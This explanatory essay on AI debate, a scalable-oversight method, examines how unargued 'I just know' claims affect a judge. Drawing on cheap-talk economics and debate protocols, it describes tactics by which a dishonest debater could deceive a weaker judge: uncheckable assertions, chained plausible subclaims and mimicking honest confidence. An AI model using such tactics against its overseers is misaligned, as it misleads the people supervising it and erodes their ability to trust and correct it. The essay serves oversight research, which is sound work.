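# Intuitive claims in AI debate: why accepting them without argument helps the dishonest debater, and what rules might prevent it

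## How AI debate is meant to reward honesty, and what an intuitive claim is

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a human, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly.

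*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper rests on many choices, and one of them may be indefensible. For instance, the agent may have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and written up only the most surprising one. A human who rates the paper as a whole could easily miss this, but a second AI system that is rewarded for finding the fault can point it out.

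Debate works only to the extent that debaters can give arguments for what they know, and a capable system may know a good deal that it can't argue for. It can then only assert these things, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give each assertion. An intuitive claim is a statement, true or false, that a debater presents as known without giving an argument for it. How a judge should treat intuitive claims is a hard and unsettled question.

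### The rules of the game

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

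Both debaters can be copies of a single model, which trains by self-play, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. The model argues against itself many times, with each verdict serving as the reward. Training strengthens whatever the winning copy did and weakens whatever the losing copy did. As one copy gets better at spotting errors, the other faces a harder opponent. People are slow and expensive judges, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the model can answer questions without debating. The user takes its opening answer, which by then ought to be one that would survive a debate.

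All of this depends on the claim that, in the debate game, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that play will settle into an equilibrium (a state in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone) where both copies tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A liar would keep losing to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training would gradually remove the lying. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, compares the judge to a juror hearing opposing expert witnesses, who could not have worked out the answer but may still be able to tell which expert has the better case.

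Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier, acting as judge, had to name a handwritten digit after seeing only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The result fits the central claim, though only on a toy problem. The rules let a debater choose a misleading pixel but not misreport its value, so every statement the judge received was true and neither program could make an intuitive claim.

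### From a large question to one checkable leaf

An answer to a real question usually depends on many considerations at once. Debate researchers picture them as an argument tree: the answer at the root splits into subclaims, the subclaims split again, and the branches end in leaves, statements that the judge can check. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, explained this to the podcast host Daniel Filan with an example from the 2018 paper. Someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bob's case makes a small tree:

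- Bali is a better choice than Alaska.
  - The traveller prefers Bali's climate.
  - The traveller can afford the flight.
  - The traveller can get there in time.
    - The passport will be ready.
      - Expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

Alice looks for the weakest point in the tree rather than going through all of it, and objects that the passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind, she loses, and the judge has only had to check how long the passport office takes. Choosing one disputed subclaim and continuing the debate on that alone is called recursion.

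The debate over the passport also gives the judge evidence about the climate and the price of the flight, though nobody discussed them. Alice stood to win by finding a fault anywhere in the tree, and the passport was the best she could find. If the flight had been unaffordable, she would have done better to attack that. Barnes describes one debater as holding a tree in its head while the other walks through it looking for a flawed leaf. If the walk ends at a sound leaf, the judge has grounds to trust the whole tree, but only to the extent that the second debater is good at finding flaws. The transcript would look the same if Alice had overlooked the price of the flight, so Barnes says that a transcript supports the winning answer only on the assumption that the loser raised the relevant criticisms.

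An arithmetic example from Irving and colleagues shows how much work recursion can save. Suppose the question is how many primes are below some large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the part with a false count, and so on. Twenty rounds narrow a range of about a million numbers to a single number. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests that one number for primality at the end. But Bob has to know at every split which half has a false count.

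Human debaters do not narrow a dispute down this neatly. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, in which people who understood tricky physics questions debated them before judges who did not. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater often dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered away from the weak parts of their case. So the team added recursion to the rules. In each round, a debater supports their position with two to four short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

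Barnes told Filan about a later addition, a small score penalty for choosing where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows where the error lies can lose points several times and win them back on reaching it, while a dishonest debater who faces a correct argument loses points without finding an error. The penalty also stops a dishonest debater from steering every debate to an irrelevant point where it ends in a draw, which Barnes regards as just as bad as a dishonest win. The rule uses the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, since a judge who had to pick the branch would only be guessing.

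### How far the method reaches in theory

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate what debate could achieve at best. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that reads a statement and outputs true or false in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

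A judge who answers a question $q$ alone can handle the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution $x$ and the judge merely checks it, the pair can handle the class NP, the problems for which $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ expresses the right answer. An opponent who may reply with $y$ turns the formula into

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y).$$

Alice wins if she has some $x$ that stands up to every reply Bob could make. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Finding perfect play in turn-limited Go is one such problem. In theory, a judge of modest ability could therefore supervise debaters exponentially more capable than itself.

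The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play optimally. Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain that, under this assumption, the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Li and colleagues point out that these protocols work for a more limited class of problems.

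In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano write that they had hoped real debaters would not need unlimited computation, because a trained model might represent a problem cleverly enough to navigate a huge argument tree and unpack only small parts of it for the judge. After experiments with human debaters, they now think a judge can trust essentially only conclusions that the honest debater has the computing power to verify. They changed their minds largely because of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer that contain an error neither debater can locate.

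Theorists ask two things of any set of debate rules, and Li and colleagues define both. Completeness means that if the original claim is true, its defender can always win by arguing honestly and correctly, no matter what the opponent does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the opponent can win with overwhelming probability by following the rules honestly, no matter what the defender does. Write $A$ and $B$ for the strategies of defender and opponent, and $A^*$ and $B^*$ for the honest ones:

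- Completeness: for a true claim, the judge accepts under $(A^*, B)$ for every $B$.
- Soundness: for a false claim, the judge rejects under $(A, B^*)$ for every $A$, except with very small probability.

A judge can easily achieve completeness or soundness by giving up the other. Accepting every claim would give perfect completeness and no soundness, and rejecting every claim would do the reverse. Intuitive claims push a judge towards one of these failures, because rejecting them all excludes truths that an honest debater cannot argue for, while accepting them all lets in whatever a dishonest debater asserts.

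### Knowledge that arrives without reasons

A strict judge could reject many true claims. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning about implications step by step, as in logic or computation, and learning from data and generalising, as in recognising a pattern. Debate suits step-by-step reasoning, which already has the shape of a tree, but generalising from data often produces no such tree. Barnes and Christiano think that human experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write down, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence which a layperson could verify at every step. The expert thinks in concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because of long experience with them.

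Machine learning routinely produces this kind of knowledge. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights after each batch of examples, strengthening patterns that predicted well. The weights keep the combined effect of the examples but no orderly record of them. In her conversation with Filan, Barnes describes a heuristic, a rule that gives answers without a chain of reasons, going through this process. The heuristic is plausible from the start and keeps working throughout training, so training keeps strengthening it, and the model ends up with it as an intuition.

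In principle, debate could handle even this. The debater would state the heuristic's score on each half of the training data, the opponent would challenge whichever score was false, and they would keep halving the data until they reached a single example, as with the primes. In practice, neither debater can do this, because a reasonably efficient learner will have discarded the scores. The model therefore cannot give the reason for its claim, even though the claim is correct and the reason is good.

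*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, treats this as a problem of length. It represents the learned heuristic as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step, including questions the human judge could not answer. Each of the oracle's answers is assumed to break down into steps a human could judge, but there might be as many steps as there are items in the AI's entire training dataset, which would be too many for anyone to write out.

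Intuitions can also grow out of arguments. In his essay *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano imagines an economist who works through many textbook models of topics such as tariffs. After enough of them, the economist can guess roughly what a model will predict without solving it. The economist can then use those guesses to consider more elaborate arguments, which lead to better guesses. With each round, the full textbook explanation behind a guess grows geometrically. Christiano says that his own intuitions about the Fourier transform, a standard tool of mathematics, came almost entirely from this kind of practice. Such intuitions carry no evidence beyond the arguments they condense, but unpacking them again may be computationally infeasible.

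The line between the two ways of knowing is therefore not sharp, since a belief can start out as reasoning and enter the debate as intuition. The judge mainly needs the debater to be able to supply the steps. Barnes is somewhat hopeful that debate training could help models do this. People may lose track of their reasons simply because they seldom need them afterwards, whereas debate training rewards a model for explaining itself, so the model might retain more of its reasons. That could preserve reasoning a model would otherwise discard, but it is much less clear that it would help with a heuristic supported only by a large number of forgotten examples.

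### Facts, probabilities and errors without an address

Intuitive claims come in three kinds, and a rule that copes with one of them may be useless against another.

The simplest kind of intuitive claim is a bare fact. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that the passport office will miss its two-week target this spring and, when Bob challenges her, add only that she knows it. The OpenAI team had a similar problem with a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed beyond doubt how a slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could easily find a compelling explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect or require debate to work when a debater has evidence but no explanation. If a debater has no evidence to show either, the judge is in the position that Irving and colleagues illustrate with a coin flip. There is no point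 in debating whether the coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals it.

A debater may also offer a bare probability, such as a 30% chance that the passport arrives in time. Debate has to allow such statements, because many good arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated confidence in it. But a single outcome cannot refute a probability. Even if the passport arrives in time, 30% may have been the right figure.

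Careless scoring also rewards exaggeration. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever's estimate was closer to the outcome, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by reporting what it believes. Under a logarithmic rule, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points over the honest debater when the statement is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of roughly 0.09 per statement. The rule scores estimates against either an outcome or the judge's verdict, so it cannot be used when no outcome ever arrives and the judge cannot check the statement.

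The third kind of intuitive claim is that the opponent's argument is wrong somewhere. Suppose Bob argues at length that the passport will come in time, and Alice replies that some step must be mistaken, though she cannot tell which. Experts often say this, with good reason. Barnes told Filan that a roundabout argument in mechanics might seem fishy to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that she would have no such sense in quantum physics.

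Alice can't use a hunch like this in a recursive debate, because she has to name the branch that contains the error. She can only guess at every split, and in a large tree with a single error she will almost certainly guess wrong. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues were using in 2019, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so Alice loses even when she is right. But if that rule were dropped, Bob could claim that any sound argument of hers has a flaw he can't locate.

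## Why a judge who accepts "I just know" gives the dishonest debater an equal chance

A dishonest debater can claim to "just know" something as easily as an honest one can. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which both sides end up giving the same reply. The question is whether RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater shows that a standard test classes the number as composite, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could find the factors, which is far too hard. The honest debater can only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can give the same reply to the honest proof, saying that some step must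 be wrong without knowing which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than finding the factors. But they found no similar way to expose the dishonest debater in the physics questions they studied.

### What an assertion is worth before and after training

Suppose the judge starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false. Let $h$ be the probability that a debater asserts the claim as known when it is true, and $d$ the probability that a debater asserts it when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief after hearing the assertion should be

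$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{asserted}) = \frac{h}{h+d}.$$

When the starting odds are not even, the judge multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, $h/d$, which measures how much more often an assertion accompanies a true claim than a false one. If the ratio is 1, the judge learns nothing from the assertion.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a model with no debate training asserts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. An assertion should then raise the judge's belief in a claim to 0.9/1.2, or 75%, and the absence of one should lower it to 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. A judge who believes whatever the model asserts and disbelieves the rest will be right 80% of the time without checking anything.

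It can't last, though. A debater with a false claim to defend gets 75% belief by asserting it and 12.5% by holding back, and asserting it is free. Training strengthens whatever wins, so the model asserts more and more of its false claims:

| Share of false claims asserted | Belief after an assertion | Belief without one | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 65% |
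| 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When $d$ is 60%, asserting a false claim still makes the judge more likely to believe it than staying silent would, so training keeps raising $d$. The rise stops at 90%, where assertion and silence leave the judge with the same belief. If $d$ went above $h$, an assertion would count against a claim, and training would push $d$ back down. The honest side can't prevent this by asserting all of its true claims, because $d$ would then rise to 100% as well.

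The table is for a judge who tracks how the debaters behave. A judge who doesn't notice the change will still be 75% confident in each assertion when 50% is justified.

Now suppose the judge requires an argument it can check, and debaters can supply one that passes the check for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After such an argument, the judge's belief in the claim should be 0.9/1.1, or about 82%. That is only a little better than the 75% for a bare assertion from an untrained model. The big difference is that training can't raise the 20% as easily as it can teach a debater to assert false claims. A debater would gain by having a convincing argument for every false claim, but it may not be able to find one. The figure may still rise as debaters learn the judge's weaknesses, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models debate formally, warns that misleading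 arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. But each such argument takes skill to build and has steps the opponent can attack, unlike a bare assertion.

### Accept, reject or split the difference

Once $d$ has caught up with $h$, the judge can accept intuitive claims, reject them, or do something in between.

If the judge accepts intuitive claims without argument, the debate loses soundness. A debater then does better by asserting whatever helps their case, so honesty is no longer what Li and colleagues call a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does.

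If the judge rejects intuitive claims, lying about one's intuitions gains nothing, but the debate loses completeness for whatever the honest debater knows only by intuition. The size of that loss depends on how much of a capable model's knowledge is intuitive. There might be no loss for an arithmetic question, but for a medical diagnosis that rests on resemblance to thousands of earlier cases, the judge might be throwing away most of what the model can contribute.

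Tossing a coin over each intuitive claim, or accepting a random share of them, doesn't help the judge separate true claims from false ones. Suppose the judge accepts each such claim with probability $p$. The judge then wrongly rejects a share $1-p$ of the true ones and wrongly accepts a share $p$ of the false ones. The two error rates add up to 1 whatever $p$ is, so changing $p$ only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Assigning every intuitive claim a 50% probability doesn't help either, since that was the judge's belief before the debate.

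When an intuitive claim accepted without argument decides a debate, the verdict also stops being useful for training debaters to be honest. The reward no longer depends on which side was right, so training favours whatever else sways the judge, such as fluency.

### How one accepted claim carries a false answer

Accepting a single intuitive claim without argument is enough to give the dishonest debater an equal chance, even if the judge properly checks everything else in the debate.

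Suppose Bob wants the judge to accept a false statement $F$. He claims $A$ and claims that $A$ implies $F$. Since $F$ is false, at least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can choose which. He will choose an $A$ that nobody can check and that obviously implies $F$. In the holiday debate, let $F$ be the statement that the passport will arrive before the flight, and suppose that it won't. For $A$, Bob asserts that the passport office will deliver every expedited passport by Friday. The flight leaves on Sunday, so the judge can easily confirm that $A$ implies $F$. When Alice challenges $A$, Bob replies that he just knows it. If the judge accepts this, the judge must also accept $F$.

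Recursion gives no protection here. Alice finds the false leaf and steers the debate to it, as an honest debater should, but the judge accepts the leaf, so the debate ends there. The result would be the same even if Bob had a hundred other leaves, all true and all checked.

A judge with a well-founded opinion about $F$ can use it to assess $A$. If $A$ implies $F$, then $A$ can't be more probable than $F$, so a judge who puts $F$ at 5% should give $A$ at most 5% before Bob asserts it. But people want debate for questions on which the judge has no well-founded opinion, and there the judge can't use this defence.

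Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can get false claims treated as established even under stricter rules. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues for it and then repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such subclaims will include at least one falsehood 99.9% of the time, and the debater can then build on the falsehoods. This takes time and some ingenuity, but the debater doesn't have to do it if the judge accepts intuitive claims.

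The dishonest debater also has a reason to steer every debate toward intuitive claims. If it would usually lose an argument over checkable facts but has an even chance in an exchange of unsupported assertions, it does best to make the answer depend on such an assertion. So intuitive claims could be common in debates where one side is lying, even if they are rare in honest debates.

### Cheap talk

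Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s. They call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. For example, an estate agent who wants a slightly higher price than the buyer does might credibly convey that a house is in the upper half of the market, but the buyer would ignore any exact figure.

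How much a message can convey depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests align. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If their interests are the same, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. A navigator who tells the captain "I just know we are too close to the rocks" has no reason to lie, since both will drown if the ship sinks, so the captain can accept the claim without proof. If their interests are exactly opposed, as in a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as babbling, the economists' term for messages unrelated to the truth.

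*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) explains why a receiver can't count on gaining anything by listening to a sender with opposed interests. The receiver can always ignore the sender and take whatever action looked best beforehand. If some message would move the receiver away from that action, the sender would send it whatever the facts were, and the receiver would do worse on average than by ignoring it.

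A judge in a debate is in a somewhat different position, because there are two speakers and one of them is on the side of the truth. The debaters' interests conflict with each other, but only the dishonest debater's conflict with the judge's. However, the judge doesn't know which debater is dishonest, and both want to win. The captain can trust the navigator because they share an interest. A judge could trust a debater in the same way only if the debater preferred to lose when it was wrong, but the zero-sum game rewards a debater for winning whether it's right or wrong.

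Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply the theory to competitive debate between language models. Their judge adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Lambda = \Lambda_0 + \ell_A + \ell_B.$$

Here $\Lambda_0$ is the judge's log-odds before the debate, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the log-likelihood ratios of the two debaters' messages. In the invented example above, an assertion adds $\log 3$, or about 1.1, before training and $\log 1$, or zero, afterwards. Chen and colleagues argue that whatever rule the judge follows, the debaters have an equilibrium in which $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are both zero. A debater's payoff depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends only on what the judge has read, so the same message works best whether the answer is true or false.

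They describe this as a worst case. It shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee any improvement, and they acknowledge that other researchers have found settings in which competitive debate did inform the judge. The model is also too pessimistic about debate as a whole, because it lets debaters send any message regardless of the facts. That assumption is accurate for intuitive claims but not for proofs or genuine quotations.

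Chen and colleagues propose that debaters help each other inform the judge instead of competing. In principle, this restores the shared interest that makes talk informative. But their current version only prompts the models to cooperate. Rewarding cooperation in training would require measuring how much each message revealed about the right answer, which a supervisor could do only if they already knew that answer.

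Longer discussion doesn't help either. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) analyses a model in which every type of speaker, trustworthy or not, wants the listener to cooperate. There, the listener still acts on their original beliefs after any finite number of extra rounds of free messages. So if a judge learns nothing from "I just know", a debater can't change that by insisting on it or repeating it.

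According to the MIT notes, a speaker whose aims don't depend on the truth may still convey some information in equilibrium, provided that all the messages it sends serve it equally well. It then has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) examines whether such equilibria survive when the speaker's aims depend slightly on the truth. With two possible states of the world, only some of them do. This kind of indifference is unlikely in a debate, because a debater will prefer a message it finds even slightly more persuasive.

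### Facts that a speaker can hide but not invent

The listener is much better off when the speaker can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently studied sellers who can verify what they tell buyers. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal each one, but he can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

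Suppose that quality runs from 1 to 10 and that buyers treat a silent seller's product as average. Sellers with a 10 will disclose it. Silence then means 9 at best, so sellers with a 9 disclose too, and so on down the scale. Milgrom finds that when communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer becomes extremely sceptical and assumes that the seller hides information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything, including the bad data. Hotz and Xiao note the condition behind both results, which is that a nearly free means of verification exists.

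*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, with many real conversations in between. The experiment with handwritten digits was pure disclosure, but a debate can also mix the two. A debater discloses when it cites a document the judge can open, and engages in cheap talk when it says it just knows.

This also shows why the sceptical approach works for checkable claims and fails for intuitive ones. Milgrom's buyer can read silence as bad news because a seller with good news would have shown it. In the earlier example, debaters could supply a checkable argument for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a missing argument should lower belief from 50% to 0.1/0.9, or 11%. Suppose that for intuitive claims they can supply an argument for only 5% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. A missing argument should then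 lower belief only to 0.95/1.93, or 49%. A judge who rejects the claim anyway is punishing the debater for not giving an argument, which honest debaters can nearly never do for such claims.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show how much a judge can gain from verification. A politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, must each submit four historical examples. The politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits a bad one loses at once. Of 40 known cases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, so both economists can easily find four, and the politician learns nothing from the mere fact that they did.

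But the economist with 32 cases can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while the one with 8 cases has only 70 options. The politician can exploit this by making an arbitrary demand, such as asking for countries with seven-letter names, which the side with more cases will find easier to meet. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the politician can do very well by randomly marking some of the possible selections beforehand and favouring whoever can present a marked one. If each economist knows what the other could submit, a rule of this kind picks the right side more than 99.99% of the time.

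Suppose now that the politician can't check the examples and the economists are free to invent them. Both can then submit anything at all, whichever of them is right. It follows from Heckett and Conitzer's definitions that no rule can then beat a coin toss. Any fixed rule gives the first economist some probability $v$ of winning under best play. Since the available moves are the same whoever is right, $v$ is the same too. If each economist is equally likely to be right, the politician chooses correctly with probability

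$$\tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-v) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This result is stronger than the worst case in Chen and colleagues' paper, because it holds for every way of playing the game well. If a debate consists entirely of assertions that both sides can make freely, a judge with no other information will be right half the time, no matter how clever the rule is.

### Whether honest confidence looks different

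One objection is that people can often tell when someone knows what they are talking about. Bluffers tend to sound too confident, while honest experts hedge in the right places. Debaters might differ in the same way, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports roughly this kind of difference. If so, the judge could accept intuitive claims that sound honest and reject the others.

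Any such difference is a likelihood ratio, and the earlier calculation applies to it. Suppose that honest debaters use a measured tone for 60% of their intuitive claims and dishonest debaters for 20%. The judge should then have 75% confidence in a measured claim. But once the judge starts to reward the measured tone, the dishonest debater does better by adopting it, and the 20% rises until the judge can learn nothing from tone. Chen and colleagues found in their transcripts that dishonest debaters used an overconfident tone to mislead the judge. If the judge learned to distrust that tone, dishonest debaters would soon switch to a modest one.

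Nerves and acting ability limit human bluffers. In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, so each can produce any manner the other can. A difference in tone could persist only if defending a false claim prevented the model from sounding as it does when defending a true one. That may be the case for some models, and may remain so for a while if training is short or the judge's preferences are hard to learn. But the rules of debate don't preserve the difference, and training the model to win tends to remove it.

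### When the opponent contradicts the claim

Debate has an opponent so that somebody will object to false claims. If Bob falsely asserts that the passport office will deliver by Friday, Alice can deny it, and the judge then hears both sides.

But Bob can deny Alice's true claims just as easily. Suppose the honest debater contradicts every false claim. The dishonest debater gains nothing by conceding a true one, so it contradicts every true claim. A contradiction is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and the judge's belief stays at 50%. Barnes made a similar point to Filan about a judge who listens to two physicists discussing a problem the judge doesn't understand. Each says the other has made a mistake, and even a very attentive listener can't tell which of them to believe. Alice's denial still helps, since it may stop a trusting judge from accepting Bob's claim outright,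 but it leaves the judge not knowing whether the claim is true.

Some rules that help with ordinary arguments do harm when debaters make intuitive claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) says that in the original proposal, the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie, but nobody can catch a lie about a claim that can't be checked. In the 2019 experiments, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. Under that rule, an uncheckable claim always stands.

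The small penalty for choosing where the debate goes next has a similar effect. If Alice accepts the penalty to steer the debate to Bob's claim about Friday, there is only his assertion against her denial, and she can't make up the penalty. An honest debater would learn not to challenge such claims.

The objection is sound when Alice has more than a denial. If the passport office has posted a notice of delays, she can show it to the judge, who will believe it over Bob's intuition. False claims are more likely than true ones to conflict with facts like this. Suppose that an honest opponent can convincingly refute 40% of false intuitive claims, while a dishonest opponent can convincingly refute 5% of true ones. The judge should then assign a claim that survives a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. This gain is modest, and it comes entirely from checkable evidence against intuitive claims.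 A dishonest debater will respond by choosing intuitive claims that have no checkable consequences, so the 40% will fall.

### What a rule has to achieve

Letting intuitive claims into a debate gives both sides more moves. Heckett and Conitzer prove that, under a fixed rule and when each side knows the other's options, extra moves for the side that ought to win never make the judge err more often, and extra moves for the other side never make the judge err less often. So admitting intuitive claims can help or hurt, depending on which side benefits more from them.

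A rule about intuitive claims therefore helps only if false claims fail under it more often than true ones. Let $t$ be the probability that a true claim survives the rule, and $f$ the probability that a false one does. A claim's survival multiplies the judge's odds that it is true by $t/f$, so survival is evidence for the claim only if $t$ is greater than $f$. Accepting everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin all make the two equal. A rule could make $t$ greater than $f$ by penalizing false claims, for example through audits and fines, or by giving the judge some evidence that the debater doesn't control.

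The values of $t$ and $f$ matter as well as their ratio. The rule just described is lenient, with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.60$. An imaginary strict rule might have $t = 0.30$ and $f = 0.03$. If half of all claims are true, a claim that survives the strict rule is 91% likely to be true, against 61% under the lenient one, so the strict rule has more soundness. But it has much less completeness, because it throws out 70% of the true claims. A judge who accepts the survivors and rejects the rest would be right 67.5% of the time under the lenient rule and 63.5% under the strict one.

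Large argument trees make this worse. Suppose an honest answer rests on ten true intuitive claims, and a dishonest answer on nine true ones and one false one. If the judge tests each claim independently and must accept all ten, the honest answer passes 60% of the time under the lenient rule and the dishonest one 38%. Under the strict rule, the honest answer passes about six times in a million. Recursion helps a great deal, because the judge then tests only the claim that the opponent selects. Under the lenient rule, the honest answer then passes 95% of the time and the dishonest one 60%. Under the strict rule, the figures are 30% and 3%. This assumes that the honest opponent knows which of the ten claims is false.

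Researchers also have to measure $t$ and $f$ on debaters trained under the rule being tested. Believing every assertion would look like a good rule if they tested it only on an untrained model that asserts 30% of its false claims.

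## The view that every claim must be argued in steps the judge can check

Under the strictest rule for intuitive claims, the judge gives no weight to any claim that a debater can't break down into steps the judge can check. A dishonest debater then gains nothing by claiming to "just know" something.

Strong mathematical results support this rule, but it excludes a good deal of knowledge, and an honest debater sometimes can't follow it even when refuting a false claim.

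### One disputed step

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office. Moses drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise how much. An AI system that drafts laws could do the same. Expert lawyers would have to read every draft closely to be sure of catching such phrases, which would make each training example very expensive.

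Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is meant to reduce this work to a single step. The name refers to the honest debater and the judge, who can both do their part with modest computing power. In its simplest form, Alice carries out a task by following written instructions, and Bob looks for mistakes:

1. Alice writes out every step she took. Where the instructions call for human judgement, she writes what she predicts a human would say.
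2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step, asking a human at most one question about it. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice did everything correctly, any step Bob names will be right. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by working through the instructions himself. So the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

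For a task of $T$ steps, the honest side's work grows as $T \log T$, which is not much more than the work of doing the task. The judge's computation grows as $l \log T$, where $l$ is the length of a question to a human. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. These growth rates hold only if the judge can skip most of the transcript and can question separate copies of the debaters, which is called cross-examination.

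The protocol still leaves room for intuition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, whose instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. Alice might say that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study, without arguing for that figure. If Bob objects, the judge can ask raters and see whether about three-quarters agree. So the strict rule can tolerate an unargued claim as long as the judge has some way of checking it.

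Human raters disagree with each other, which weakens the guarantee and increases the number of human judgements needed. Small errors in Alice's predictions can add up over a long task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that when the raters' probabilities of saying yes shift slightly, the chance of a final yes shifts by at most $K$ times as much. The number of human judgements then grows as $K^2$, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure, though reaching 99% would take well over a hundred repetitions.

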